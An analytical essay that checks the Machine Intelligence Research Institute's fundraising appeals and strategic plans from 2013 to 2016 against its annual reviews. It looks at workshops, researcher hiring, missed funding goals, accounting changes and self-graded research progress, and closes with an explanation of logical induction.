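# What MIRI told donors it would do, and what it reported doing, 2013–2020

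## MIRI, its appeals to donors and its annual reviews

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is a non-profit in Berkeley, California, that works on the risks of advanced AI. Brian Atkins, Sabine Atkins and Eliezer Yudkowsky founded it in July 2000 as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, according to Timelines' *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*. From 2013 to 2020 it was mainly a research group. In *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update* (2024), it put policy and communications ahead of research.

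MIRI depends on gifts and grants; ebook sales brought in only about $7,000 in 2014. So it regularly asked supporters for money and told them what the money would pay for. Its leaders also published accounts of what it had done, starting with its work in 2013. Readers can compare the two sets of posts to check, item by item, whether MIRI did what it had asked people to fund.

### From outreach to research

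Until 2004 the institute was just Yudkowsky, doing early research. Luke Muehlhauser, its executive director from November 2011 to 2015, wrote in MIRI's *2013 in Review* that by 2006 most of its work was outreach, and remained so until early 2013. The institute ran a yearly conference, the Singularity Summit. It also ran Less Wrong, a community blog that grew out of the Sequences, Yudkowsky's long series of essays on how to reason well.

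MIRI began publishing its plans before it moved to research. *Machine Intelligence Research Institute Strategic Plan 2011* (2011) came out that August, as part of what the institute called an effort to increase transparency. In May 2012 Holden Karnofsky of GiveWell, which recommends charities to donors, explained on Less Wrong why GiveWell did not plan to recommend the institute.

On 6 December 2012 Singularity University (2012), a training organisation in Silicon Valley, announced that it had bought the Summit. By then the institute's rationality courses had moved to a separate body, the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR). In the Singularity Institute's *December 2012 Newsletter* (2012) Muehlhauser called this the biggest shift in operations since 2006. The institute also changed its name. MIRI (2013) explained on 30 January that it had promised to do so as part of the sale, so that nobody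 would confuse the institute with the buyer.

That same December, MIRI told donors that its movement-building was "Mission Accomplished Well Enough to Pivot to Research" and that most of the money from the sale was going into a separate fund for Friendly AI researchers. (Friendly AI research was MIRI's name at the time for technical work on making very capable AI act well.) None of the annual reviews from 2013 to 2018 mentions that fund.

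On 13 April 2013, Muehlhauser set out MIRI's new strategy, which gave two reasons for cutting outreach (MIRI, 2013). It was unclear that more outreach would achieve much, and university centres at Oxford and Cambridge had started doing the same work with prestige that MIRI could not match. MIRI also decided against spending much on papers that explain existing ideas, since a survey article and a book by the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom were on the way. It planned to spend a minority of its research budget on strategic research, meaning work on how AI is likely to develop and what people can do about it now, because few people could do it well.

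The priority was mathematics, including problems such as the "Löbian obstacle", the difficulty a self-modifying program has in trusting a successor that reasons by the same logic. Muehlhauser's argument for this was partly about recruitment. He said a mathematician could work on a clearly stated problem without sharing any of MIRI's worries about AI, and pointed out that Timothy Gowers, a Fields Medalist, had commented on a draft result within hours of its going online.

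Under the strategy, MIRI committed to hold several research workshops, describe open problems in writing, and host visiting fellows during the rest of 2013. It expected each workshop to cost about $5,000. It made no commitments about hiring. Muehlhauser thought small workshops were a cheaper way to find out what produced good research.

At the end of 2013 MIRI had five full-time staff: Muehlhauser, deputy director Louie Helm, program manager Malo Bourgon, program management analyst Alex Vermeer, and Yudkowsky, the only researcher. Muehlhauser defended having four non-researchers to one researcher by arguing that researchers should not have to write grant proposals or organise events. MIRI also used contractors, who worked more than 2,500 hours that year.

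### The plans and the reviews

MIRI told donors about its plans in two kinds of post. One kind, the fundraiser post, asked for money directly. From 2012 to 2014 these posts announced matching challenges, in which large donors add a set sum for each dollar that others give, up to a cap. The cap was $115,000 in December 2012, $200,000 for the July 2013 challenge (MIRI, 2013) and $250,000 for the challenge that opened on 2 December 2013 (MIRI, 2013).

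A matching donation can depend less on other people's giving than it seems to. In a footnote to MIRI's *2014 Winter Matching Challenge* (2014), Muehlhauser disclosed that the investor Peter Thiel had pledged $150,000 unconditionally and another $100,000 only if others gave.

Earlier drives had named one sum, but in *2015 MIRI Summer Fundraiser* (2015) Nate Soares, who had taken over from Muehlhauser as executive director, described what MIRI would do at several levels of funding. The drive that MIRI (2015) opened on 1 December worked the same way. *MIRI Update and Fundraising Case*, from the autumn of 2016, had a single goal of $750,000, but *MIRI 2017 Fundraiser and Strategy Update* (2017) went back to several targets, as did the 2018 fundraiser post. In *MIRI 2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020), MIRI told supporters that its finances were good and that it would not run a winter fundraiser.

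MIRI also set out its plans in strategy posts. After its April 2013 post, it published *Our mid-2014 strategic plan* (2014) and an update by Soares in August 2016. It published no mid-year plan in 2015. In *2015 in review*, Bourgon (2016) explained that the funding levels of the summer fundraiser had served as the plan instead.

Muehlhauser published his review of 2013 in five parts and planned a sixth, the strategic plan for mid-2014. In the opening part of MIRI's *2013 in Review*, he called the exercise "qualitative and personal" because he had not found numbers that tracked what MIRI cared about. He said this was partly his fault, because he had never set deadlines for finding them. His review of 2014 was a single shorter post, in which he said the previous year's longer format had taken more effort than it was worth.

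Bourgon took over the annual reviews, starting with the one for 2015. In *2016 in review* (2017), he stated that he would compare the year's activities with earlier goals and predictions. *2017 in review* (2018) came out very late. *2018 in review* (2019) is the last of the six reviews.

| Year | Plans published in the year | Review of the year |
|---|---|---|
| 2012 | Matching challenge, December (unsigned) | None in this series |
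| 2013 | Strategy, April (Muehlhauser); matching challenges, July and December (unsigned) | Five parts, about December 2013 to April 2014 (Muehlhauser) |
| 2014 | Strategic plan, June (Muehlhauser); matching challenge, December (Muehlhauser) | One post, spring 2015 (Muehlhauser) |
| 2015 | Summer fundraiser (Soares); winter fundraiser, December (MIRI) | July 2016 (Bourgon) |
| 2016 | Strategy update, August (Soares); autumn fundraiser (Soares) | March 2017 (Bourgon) |
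| 2017 | Winter fundraiser, December (Bourgon) | November 2018 (Bourgon) |
| 2018 | Winter fundraiser (Bourgon) | May 2019 (Bourgon) |

The names matter because they show whether people were reviewing their own plans. Muehlhauser reviewed his own. In 2015 and 2016 Soares made the main plans and Bourgon reviewed them, which was slightly more independent, although Bourgon had become Soares's second-in-command by the time he wrote the reviews. MIRI's list of posts names Bourgon as the author of both the fundraisers and the reviews for 2017 and 2018.

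The research grades also came from inside MIRI. From 2015 on, the reviews list predicted and actual levels of progress for most research areas. Scott Garrabrant, who led MIRI's work on the mathematics of ideal reasoning, supplied both for 2018. The grades in the earlier reviews are unattributed.

### How to score a plan

How strictly it is fair to hold MIRI to a plan depends on the plan's wording. In April 2013 MIRI made a firm promise: "We will host several math research workshops". The same list includes "We may hire new mathematical researchers, but we might not", which commits MIRI to nothing. The June 2014 plan includes more loose intentions, such as offering cash prizes for research progress and advertising in mathematics journals. It is worth knowing if nothing came of these, but that should not count as a failure.

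Judging whether MIRI carried out a plan that depended on funding requires first checking whether it received the funding. MIRI owed donors the larger team described in its 2015 fundraiser only if they gave enough to pay for it. A goal counts as a stretch goal if its author warned in advance that MIRI may well miss it, as Muehlhauser did with his goal of raising $1.7 million in 2014. Falling short of a stretch goal still counts as a miss, but it is weaker evidence about his reliability than a broken promise would be.

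Many items in the plans begin "we plan to", which is somewhere between a promise and an intention. It is reasonable to treat such an item as a firm commitment when it names a definite product, like a book or a paper. Muehlhauser warned in June 2014 that tactics "will probably change quickly as we try things and learn", so a change of method that MIRI later explained should not count heavily against it.

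Each plan then gets one of six outcomes:

- Met: MIRI did what it said, by the date it gave or, where it gave none, within about a year. In July 2013 it promised workshops for September and December, and it held both.
- Met late: MIRI did it, but after the date it gave or well over a year later.
- Partly met: MIRI delivered some of what it described, or a smaller number.
- Replaced: MIRI dropped the plan and did something else for the same purpose. In December 2012 it said that Yudkowsky would publish a sequence of posts on open problems in Friendly AI. One early write-up took about two months of researcher time, so MIRI had him explain the problems quickly on Facebook while others turned his notes into articles.
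- Missed: MIRI did not do it, or fell well short, and put nothing in its place.
- Not reported: no later review mentions it.

The July 2013 appeal asked for money towards "new offices, researcher endowments" as a single item. MIRI moved to a larger office in downtown Berkeley that year, but its reviews never mention the endowments. The office part of the item is therefore classed as met and the endowments part as not reported.

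Vagueness is a bigger problem than classification. Almost any active research group would keep a promise of "several more research papers", and the matching-challenge posts all ended their lists with a note that MIRI was still looking into other projects. A high rate of kept promises of this kind is weak evidence of good planning. Items with a number, a date or a named product are much more informative.

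### Why the money figures do not line up

MIRI's fundraising totals are harder to compare than they should be because MIRI changed how it counted. In the fundraising part of its *2013 in Review* (2014), "2013" runs from March 2013 to the end of February 2014. Muehlhauser reasonably chose these dates because the winter drive ran through December and January, and some of its donations arrived only in February. His totals therefore do not match the institute's tax forms, which follow the calendar year.

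During 2014 MIRI switched to accrual accounting, under which an organisation records income when it becomes due and costs when it incurs them, regardless of when the cash moves. Muehlhauser used the calendar year from then on, so both of his reviews include gifts from January and February 2014, as he pointed out. He set the $1.7 million goal for March 2014 to March 2015 but reported the result for January to December 2014. In 2017 Bourgon was still warning readers that the accounting change made it hard to compare the years.

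Smaller differences come from corrections to the donor database. In December, the organisers of the autumn 2016 drive reported a total of $589,248. Three months later Bourgon reported $595,947, about one per cent more. Gifts in cryptocurrency are harder to value. About a third of the money from the 2013 fundraising year was a single gift of XRP, which Muehlhauser entered at $525,000, its value when it arrived. By late March 2014 MIRI had sold roughly a quarter of its XRP for about $227,000, so the gift may well have been worth more than the amount he entered.

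In the 2018 review, Bourgon counted the renovation of a new office as a cost of that year, while the audited accounts treat it as an asset that loses value over time. MIRI raised more than $2 million in 2016, which brought it under a Californian law that requires an audit. Auditors have checked its accounts from that year on, but they do not check whether it carried out its plans.

This matters little when a target and a result are far apart, but it means that a gap of a few per cent between them proves nothing.

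### A worked example: two ebooks

In July 2013 MIRI asked for money to publish, among other things, two ebooks of existing material. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* collects the blog posts Hanson and Yudkowsky exchanged in late 2008 about whether AI systems will be able to improve themselves very quickly, along with a transcript of their in-person debate in 2011. The other ebook was an edited version of the Sequences.

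MIRI met this goal. The debate came out at the start of September 2013, which was quick, since the July appeal was only two months old and had set no date. MIRI listed it as a new ebook in the December appeal. In the outreach part of MIRI's *2013 in Review*, Muehlhauser gave a rough measure of its reach, reporting at least 1,240 downloads by people who came through MIRI's website.

The Sequences ebook took much longer. In January 2014 Muehlhauser listed it among his plans for that year. MIRI included it again in its June 2014 plan, explaining that the people who had contributed most to Friendly AI research had read the essays, and that reading them seemed to help. In December 2014 MIRI was asking donors to support the last of the editing. The book appeared in March 2015 as *Rationality: From AI to Zombies*, so MIRI met this goal late.

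Muehlhauser acknowledged the delay in his review of 2014. He wrote that the year's outreach had matched his goals except for the Sequences ebook, which he had planned for 2014 and which had slipped to March 2015. That is accurate against the most recent version of the plan, but MIRI had told donors in December 2012 to expect both ebooks "in the coming months". The Sequences took 27 months from then, and the delay he reported covers only the last three.

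## 2013 and 2014: the first researchers and a missed fundraising goal

### The workshops of 2013

MIRI easily kept its promises for 2013 workshops, holding five. It had expected four to eight participants at each workshop after April, but according to the research part of MIRI's *2013 in Review*, only the July one was that small. The other three had 11 to 13.

The April workshop was the broadest. Twelve people tried as many open problems as they could over three weeks, though only five stayed throughout. MIRI used the workshop to learn which problems were tractable and which people were good at them. The later workshops lasted a week each and had narrower subjects, such as decision theory in September. Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute hosted the November workshop, and the December workshop led to seven technical reports.

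In all, 35 researchers took part. Fifteen had doctorates, and three were assistant professors or more senior faculty. MIRI received 227 serious applications between June and December. Muehlhauser judged 60 of the applicants promising, and 23 of those attended a workshop that year. About half of the 23 had previously had little or no contact with MIRI.

MIRI wanted its workshops and written descriptions of open problems to help it find people to hire, introduce more researchers to its problems, and make progress on them. Muehlhauser said it had achieved all three aims, but added that introducing researchers to the problems "didn't lead to as much independent Friendly AI work as I had hoped".

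He had several theories about why. Almost all the participants were under 30 and had published little. The senior researchers he talked to often complained that MIRI's work was not formal or clear enough to follow without a lot of effort. He also thought people made more useful progress when they had Friendly AI in mind than when they treated a problem as ordinary mathematics. This fits poorly with his argument from April 2013 that mathematicians did not need to share MIRI's worries. He still believed outsiders could do much of the work, but he now expected less from them.

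On the third aim, Muehlhauser's impression was that MIRI had published about as much Friendly AI research in 2013 as in the previous 13 years combined. But he added that MIRI had not tried to publish such research before, and that if unpublished work counted, Yudkowsky alone had done far more from 2000 to 2012 than MIRI and its workshops did in 2013.

In April 2013, MIRI made a firm commitment to host several visiting fellows that year, but the five-part review doesn't mention whether it did. Eight researchers visited in 2014, for a few days or weeks each.

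### Little progress on measuring progress

In the operations part of MIRI's *2013 in Review*, Muehlhauser admitted that until very recently MIRI had made little progress on finding good metrics or testing its methods by experiment. The main reason he gave was that he and Helm had spent too much of the year on administrative work such as payroll, visas, the donor database and the new office. He thought he should have handed more of this to Bourgon sooner, and he regretted handling the logistics of some workshops himself. Work on metrics had also seemed less urgent to him than MIRI's research, which he called a poor reason for not setting deadlines.

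Muehlhauser promised to give the problem higher priority and to set regular deadlines. In the part on strategic research, MIRI also suggested a survey of the people it hoped to influence. Muehlhauser did not report on either in his review of 2014, which again relied on counts of papers and events and on his own impressions. He may have made progress privately, but donors never saw it.

The plans for 2014 included one clear numerical target. Muehlhauser intended to publish at least four interviews with experts a month, because each took only a few hours of staff time. MIRI met the target, publishing 54 that year, an average of four and a half a month. By the middle of the year, when most of the 54 were already under way, it had decided that the interviews were bringing diminishing returns and had stopped giving them priority.

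### The first two researchers

MIRI had not committed to hiring anyone in 2013. By that December its plans were more definite, and MIRI (2013) put hiring researchers first among the uses for donors' money. Early in 2014 Muehlhauser wrote that he expected to hire two workshop participants in the first half of the year. MIRI (2014) announced the two hires, Benja Fallenstein and Soares, on 13 March, and they joined in April. Fallenstein had attended four workshops. Soares, who later became executive director, had worked through much of MIRI's list of recommended courses in time for the December workshop.

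So MIRI carried out this plan on time. The forecast was easy, since Muehlhauser seems to have chosen both people already and was waiting for a visa for one of them. The hires are better evidence that the workshops worked, since MIRI had found its first two recruits through them within a year. Muehlhauser (2014), in *one medical expansion of miri*, posted the talk in which he told supporters about the hires. He suggested they write down March 2014 as the month MIRI began building its Friendly AI team.

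*MIRI’s April 2014 Newsletter* (Muehlhauser 2014) advertised for another mathematician, a science writer and an executive assistant. No further full-time researcher joined that year, and Muehlhauser did not say in his review what happened to the other two posts.

The summary at the top of MIRI's review of 2014 makes it look as if MIRI hired three full-time technical researchers that year, when it hired two. Muehlhauser wrote that MIRI "now has four full-time technical researchers instead of just one", comparing the time of writing with the start of 2014. The three at the end of 2014 were Yudkowsky, Fallenstein and Soares. The fourth, Patrick LaVictoire, joined in March 2015. The statement was accurate when Muehlhauser wrote it, and he gave LaVictoire's start date further down.

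### The $1.7 million goal

All four matching challenges in 2013 and 2014 reached their caps. The last two were for $200,000 in the summer of 2014 (MIRI, 2014) and $100,000 that winter.

MIRI did much worse against its goal for the whole year. In the fundraising part of MIRI's *2013 in Review*, Muehlhauser said he aimed to raise $1.7 million and warned that there was "a substantial probability we will fail to meet it". He argued that MIRI could now put far more money to good use, because it had three full-time researchers, several people it might hire, and dozens of good candidates for workshops. He expected to spend more time on fundraising than in earlier years.

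The $1.7 million goal was about 8% more than the $1.57 million or so that MIRI had raised in the previous fundraising year, excluding donated services. But the earlier total included the large gift of XRP from a new donor, Jed McCaleb. Without another gift of that size, Muehlhauser would need to raise about 63% more than he had from everyone else that year.

MIRI raised $1,237,557 in 2014, about 73% of its $1.7 million goal and roughly $462,000 short. The goal ran to March 2015 and the reported total only to December 2014, but the different end dates don't change the outcome. To reach the goal, MIRI would have had to raise $462,000 more in January and February 2015 than in the same two months of 2014, an increase of more than twice what the whole winter challenge raised.

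Muehlhauser admitted in the review that fundraising "fell far short of our original (very ambitious) goal". He did not repeat the $1.7 million goal, so readers had to find an older post to work out the shortfall. He explained that MIRI had decided shortly after setting the goal to focus on recruiting instead, and he thought this had been the right choice.

That explanation is hard to reconcile with what MIRI was telling donors at the time. Muehlhauser set the goal in the spring. In June, MIRI's mid-2014 strategic plan still listed "Fundraise heavily" among its top three goals for the next six to twelve months. The plan repeated the $1.7 million figure and announced a search for a full-time Director of Development. Either the change of priority came later than "shortly thereafter" suggests, or the June plan was already out of date when Muehlhauser published it. MIRI mentioned no change in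 its July or December appeals. In December, it told donors that it had done "substantially more fundraising" before that month than in the year before.

Muehlhauser's explanation that recruiting came first may still be true. A small organisation can raise more in a year while giving fundraising less attention than it had planned. The 2014 tax filing, as reproduced in Civic Intelligence's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute Inc*, lists $48,521 in fundraising spending, about 5% of all costs. But Muehlhauser offered the explanation only after MIRI missed its goal, and donors could not have known about it while they were giving.

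He also wrote that MIRI had raised "slightly less" in 2014 than in 2013, and only because the 2013 total included McCaleb's one-off gift. The tax filings collected in ProPublica's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute Inc* support the first claim, showing contributions of $1,329,419 for 2013 and $1,237,556 for 2014, a fall of 7%. The fall is no longer slight, at 21%, if the 2014 figure is compared with the $1.57 million that Muehlhauser had reported a year earlier for March 2013 to February 2014.

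The choice of period also affects Muehlhauser's other claim, that donations "grew slightly" when McCaleb's gifts in both years are excluded. They grew by about 8% using the March-to-February figure for 2013, and by about 40% using the calendar-year tax figures, assuming that the 2013 filing includes the XRP at the value he gave. No single set of figures makes both of his uses of "slightly" true. If this is an error, it didn't make MIRI look better, because he could have claimed much faster growth using the calendar-year figures.

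The missed goal did not leave MIRI short of money. ProPublica lists spending of $702,093 in 2013 and $947,787 in 2014, an increase of 35%. Contributions still exceeded the higher figure by about $290,000.

### More papers, fewer workshops

The first goal of the June 2014 plan was to produce more Friendly AI research, and MIRI met it. Muehlhauser counted 14 technical papers and reports in 2014, up from 10 in 2013. He noted in a footnote that seven of the 2013 items were unusually short reports from the December workshop, so the real increase was larger than the difference between the totals.

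His counting was loose in other ways. One of the 14 is a series of blog posts, which Muehlhauser described as semi-technical, by Rob Bensinger, a part-time writer for MIRI. In his earlier review, Muehlhauser had listed 12 pieces of Friendly AI research for 2013, including a short philosophical paper of his own and a paper by LaVictoire and co-authors on cooperation between programs, both of which are missing from the later count of 10. The finding that output rose still holds, but the exact numbers are only rough.

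MIRI also published *Aligning superintelligence with human interests*, the overview of its technical agenda that it had promised in June. The paper set out what MIRI later called agent foundations, its mathematical research on how an ideal reasoner should reason and decide. Muehlhauser had said in June that AI researchers were starting to ask what they and their students could work on, and MIRI answered them with the overview. It is probably the most useful thing MIRI delivered from its 2014 plans.

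MIRIx was another success. Through this programme, which it launched in 2014, MIRI pays for independently organised local groups to study its research problems. MIRI promised donors in July that the programme would grow, and it grew from 8 groups that month to 13 in December and 14 by the time of the review. About 85 people had attended at least one workshop.

MIRI held far fewer research workshops of its own in 2014 than in 2013. The December 2013 appeal asked for money to run more of them, and in March 2014 Muehlhauser told supporters that MIRI was planning more "like we did last year", in several formats. It held one in May for people who had already attended a workshop. Counting the December 2013 workshop, which began while that appeal was running, MIRI held two, so it partly met its plan. The July and December appeals of 2014 again mentioned "multiple research workshops", but the only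 one they named was a conference at Cambridge University in May 2015.

Muehlhauser explained that the staff researchers needed time to write up existing results and MIRI wanted to focus more on recruiting. The first reason is convincing, given how many papers came out. It also fits what he had written in June, that newcomers struggled to contribute at workshops and needed better preparation. The second is odd, because recruiting had been the workshops' first aim and both new researchers had come from them. MIRI went back to workshops for the summer of 2015, and about 25 researchers had already confirmed that they could attend an introductory one.

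MIRI mostly carried out its smaller publishing plans. In its December 2013 appeal, MIRI promised an introductory ebook, *Smarter Than Us*, which it released within months. It also promised a reader's guide to Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* "in the coming months". MIRI ran an online reading group on the book first, and in spring 2015 it was still planning to assemble the guide from the reading group.

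### Plans that MIRI stopped mentioning

MIRI's June plan and the July appeal included several other ideas that Muehlhauser passed over, or nearly so, in his review of the year.

| Plan | How MIRI worded it in 2014 | What the 2014 review says | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tutorials on the research agenda in many cities | "We plan to" (June); developing and testing them (July) | Nothing | Not reported |
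| Short workshops just for tutorials | "may" | Nothing | Not reported |
| Cash prizes for research progress | "may" | Nothing | Not reported |
| Adverts in mathematics and computing journals | "may" | Nothing | Not reported |
| Collaboration with UC Berkeley | "In discussion" (June); still discussing (July) | Nothing | Not reported |
| Director of Development | "Seeking to hire" | More fundraising staff would help | Missed |
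| Corporate sponsorship | Would explore it, "not optimistic" | Nothing | Not reported |
| Federal research grants | Investigating (July) | Nothing | Not reported |

Corporate sponsorship counts little against MIRI, like the items marked "may", because Muehlhauser had doubted it from the start. The tutorials are more serious, because MIRI had a definite plan for them in June and listed them in July among the activities that donations would support. By December they had disappeared from the list, along with the Berkeley talks and federal funding. In 2014 MIRI published a study guide to its research and gave a few technical talks to academic audiences, which served some of the same purpose. If these had replaced the tutorials, Muehlhauser could have said so in one sentence.

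MIRI started applying for grants in late 2013, received none in that fundraising year, and said in June 2014 that it did not expect to win much before the end of the year. According to MIRI's *Grants and fundraisers* (2015), it won $299,310 in July 2015 from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that was using a $10 million donation from Elon Musk to fund AI safety research. Of the $299,310, $250,000 was for MIRI's own research over three years, and the rest was for AI Impacts, a project on the likely effects of advanced AI.

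### Why research grew slowly

Muehlhauser said that the research programme's growth in 2014 "fell short of my earlier goals", which he attributed mostly to a lack of staff to start new recruitment efforts. He did not say what those goals were, and the June plan gave no number of researchers to hire, so outsiders cannot tell how large the shortfall was. He admitted the shortfall without being pressed, when he could have mentioned only the two new researchers and the 14 MIRIx groups.

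His explanation is plausible, and it reflects badly on his earlier decision to hold off hiring operations staff. Around the end of 2013, Muehlhauser had written in his operations review that he did not intend to add more full-time staff there unless MIRI expanded its operations significantly in 2014. He agreed with GiveWell that growing by hiring was difficult and risky. By the spring he had changed his mind and was advertising for support staff, but a year later he was still looking for them, although MIRI had the money to pay them. In early 2015 MIRI brought in two contractors to do some of the work, one to look after the MIRIx groups and one to help organise that summer's workshops.

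## 2015 and 2016: a plan for ten researchers

### Five funding targets

When Soares became executive director in June 2015, he changed how MIRI asked for money. On 1 July MIRI announced that it was trying a fundraiser without matching. GiveWell and the writer Ben Kuhn had questioned whether matching worked, and most of MIRI's large donors were happy to give regardless of what other people gave. For the summer fundraiser, MIRI (2015) published five funding targets and described what it would do if it reached each one.

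Donors fell far short of the top three targets of $1.5 million, $3 million and $6 million, the last of which would have paid for a second research team. *Targets 1 and 2* (2015) describes MIRI's plans for the two lower targets, $250,000 and $500,000. MIRI had three researchers at the time and enough money to hire two more. With $250,000 it would hire another one to three, for a team of six to eight, without running out of money any sooner. With $500,000 it would expand to "a roughly ten-person core research team", hire one or two type theorists and start a visiting scholar programme. MIRI thought ten was about as many as it could reach soon without recruiting much harder. Soares gave a rough timescale on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for people trying to do as much good as they can, where he wrote that the money would let MIRI grow to ten "over the course of the year".

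The drive raised about $632,000 from 263 donors, more than any earlier MIRI fundraiser. The total was well past the second target, so MIRI owed it to donors to carry out the second plan.

### Counting the researchers

In MIRI's review of 2015, published in July 2016 (MIRI 2016), Bourgon wrote that MIRI had doubled its research team from three to six. That is accurate for 2015. MIRI began the year with Yudkowsky, Fallenstein and Soares. Soares then moved to running the organisation, and LaVictoire, Jessica Taylor, Andrew Critch and Scott Garrabrant joined.

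The team's growth in 2015 is a poor measure of what the summer donations added. LaVictoire already worked at MIRI when the drive opened, and MIRI had told donors it could already pay for the next two hires, who were Taylor in August and Critch in September. Only Garrabrant, who arrived in December, was an additional hire. MIRI therefore ended 2015 with the smallest team it had said $250,000 would fund, after raising two and a half times that amount. Bourgon wrote that he was pleased with the growth, but readers needed the July 2015 posts to see that most of it was already in place or funded before the drive.

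On the last day of the drive, MIRI (2015) announced that one more researcher, the mathematician and former Google engineer Mihály Bárász, would join in the autumn. In December it added a note that he had deferred until 2016. In October 2016 he still had not started, and Bourgon still listed him as signed on. MIRI could hardly have prevented his delay, but it accounts for only one of the four missing researchers.

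MIRI also spent some of the extra money on research by people not included in the headcount. After the summer drive, it began paying its research associates, who were based at other institutions and had mostly been unpaid, and it took on three interns during the year.

Hiring slowed further in 2016. Bourgon explained in July that MIRI had held back on hiring in the first half of the year to settle in the new people and would expand again by the end of the year. Ryan Carey joined in September as an assistant research fellow, a junior post of one to two years, bringing the total to seven researchers. That month MIRI (2016) told donors that it would spend about $1.75 million that year instead of the budgeted $1.825 million, because it had hired fewer researchers than expected. Lack of money does not seem to have limited hiring up to that point.

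Even so, when MIRI received a $500,000 grant that September, it said the money would help "effect another doubling of the research team" (MIRI, 2016). Its eventual goal was now 13 to 17 technical staff.

In March 2017, MIRI still had seven fellows and assistant fellows, according to its review of 2016 (MIRI, 2017). Bourgon conceded that growth had been "somewhat slower than expected" and predicted that MIRI would reach ten in the next three to four months. By counting assistant fellows, he made the goal slightly easier to reach, since MIRI had originally set it for its "core" team. Twenty months after the summer drive opened, MIRI had added two of the five researchers it needed beyond those it could already afford. It had partly met the goal by then, and was late on any reading of "over the course of the year".

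### The other four goals

Bourgon's review of 2015 lists five operational goals from the middle of that year, one of which was the team of ten. He also reported on the other four.

MIRI wanted the type theorists for a project on programs that reason about themselves. Type theory lies between mathematics and computer science, and some programming languages based on it let people write a program together with a proof that it is correct. MIRI wanted tools that would let a program in such a language represent and check other programs in the same language, so that researchers could study self-reference in working code instead of in equations. It advertised for a type theorist, ran a workshop on the subject in April 2016 and had an intern, Jack Gallagher, start on the tools. It hired no type theorist, and in March 2017 Bourgon said the post would stay empty for at least another six months. He thought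 Gallagher's contributions were useful, but Gallagher was an intern, not the full-time specialist MIRI had described to donors, so MIRI missed this goal.

MIRI had planned a visiting scholar programme, in which it would pay a few professors' salaries for a summer while they worked with its staff. Instead, it ran a colloquium series of about three weeks in 2016 with the Future of Humanity Institute, and more than fifty researchers came for shorter stays. Bourgon explained the change openly. The series probably introduced MIRI to more people, but short visits leave much less time for joint research, which was the purpose of the original plan.

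MIRI had also said in 2015 that it would focus that year on "a few high-quality publications in elite venues". Bourgon graded the result "moderate (but not great) progress", which seems fair, so the goal counts as partly met. The best two papers appeared in 2016 at UAI, a leading conference on reasoning under uncertainty. One, by Jan Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, solved an old problem in game theory. The other was only partly MIRI's work. Laurent Orseau of Google DeepMind wrote it with Stuart Armstrong of the Future of Humanity Institute, who was also a MIRI research associate.

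For its remaining goal, MIRI said only that it was "looking into options" for getting public feedback on its research from independent researchers. In July 2016 Bourgon reported that an external review was under way, and in March 2017 he pointed to the one that Open Philanthropy, a large funder that grew out of GiveWell, had published in September 2016. The review met the goal, although Open Philanthropy ran it to help decide on a grant.

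A later project, on corrigibility, never began. A corrigible system has no incentive to deceive, manipulate or resist the people who operate it. MIRI's *End-of-the-year fundraiser and grant successes* (2016) listed a $75,000 grant for the project, won with the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell. Most of the money was for a researcher at Berkeley who would work with Russell and LaVictoire, but they could not fill the post in time. Bourgon disclosed this in a footnote to the review of 2016.

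### Grading the research

MIRI's main goal was research progress, and from 2015 its reviews graded that progress against predictions in five areas.

| Area | What it asks | 2015: predicted / reported | 2016: predicted / reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logical uncertainty and naturalized induction | How to judge mathematical claims one has not yet proved, and how to learn about a world one is part of | Modest / sizable | Sizable / sizable |
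| Decision theory | What it means to ask "what if I chose differently?", and how to choose on that basis | Modest / modest | Modest / modest |
| Vingean reflection | How a system can trust a successor whose reasoning it cannot follow in detail | Modest / modest | Limited / modest-to-strong |
| Error tolerance | How to build systems that people can still correct after making mistakes in the design | Modest / limited | Modest / limited |
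| Value specification | How to tell a system what people actually want | Limited / limited | Modest / weak-to-modest |

Of the ten grades, five matched the prediction, two beat it and three fell below it. The record is believable, and MIRI deserves credit for printing the misses. But nobody defined the grades, and the scale was changing, since "weak-to-modest" and "modest-to-strong" appear only among the 2016 results.

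The predictions are also weaker evidence than they seem, because MIRI did not publish them in advance. In a strategy update of 5 August, MIRI (2016) revealed that they were Soares's own. He had written his summary of 2015 early in 2016, comparing the year's progress with expectations he remembered or had noted. He made his predictions for 2016 early in the year, but donors first saw them in the August update. By then he already knew about a "sizable new logical uncertainty result" in the area where he had predicted sizable progress. Soares promised to publish his predictions early in the year from 2017 onwards, which suggests that he saw the problem.

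A statement Soares had made in public is a better test, because anyone could look it up. In a question session on the Effective Altruism Forum in October (MIRI, 2016), he recalled telling the same forum a year earlier that he would be thrilled by serious progress on any of five named problems within five years. He now claimed serious progress on two of them, and perhaps three, though he was still judging his own organisation's work.

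In 2016, MIRI made less progress than it had predicted on error tolerance and value specification, areas where it had planned to increase its effort. These were the main subjects of the machine learning agenda, its new programme for making systems like today's safe, on which it had planned to spend about half its research time. It made much more progress than predicted on Vingean reflection, which it had made a lower priority, because a result from another area turned out to apply there.

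Bourgon said MIRI fell short because the work was at a very early stage and because staff had spent less time on research in the second half of the year than planned while they wrote up results and proposals. In August Soares had been looking forward to a few months of uninterrupted research at the end of the year. In October he said that MIRI had probably spent too long on write-ups, including the machine learning agenda, and could have written less and written it faster. Bourgon repeated this in the review as one of the main errors of 2016, and MIRI said it would spend less time on papers in 2017.

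### Logical induction

Logical induction, which Garrabrant and four colleagues published in September 2016, was the result that helped with Vingean reflection. Bourgon called it possibly MIRI's most significant technical result to date.

Standard probability theory assumes a reasoner that already knows every logical consequence of its beliefs, so it gives no guidance to one that has not had time to work out whether a mathematical statement is true. Sensible guesses about such statements should respect known logical relations. For example, if a computation cannot output both 3 and 7, the probabilities of those outputs should add up to no more than 1. The guesses should also follow observed patterns. Someone who has seen enough digits of pi should expect as many 8s as 3s, even without a proof. In 2015 MIRI found one algorithm that respected logical relations and another that followed observed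 patterns, but the two seemed incompatible.

Garrabrant found a way to do both by treating probabilities as prices in a market. A share in a statement pays a dollar if the statement proves true, and the share's price is the reasoner's probability that it will. The reasoner counts as a logical inductor if no trader with an efficiently computable strategy can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited sum. If the reasoner kept ignoring a logical relation or a pattern, some trader could keep making money from the mistake, so this one condition covers both requirements. The paper gives an algorithm that meets the condition, but it is much too slow for practical use.

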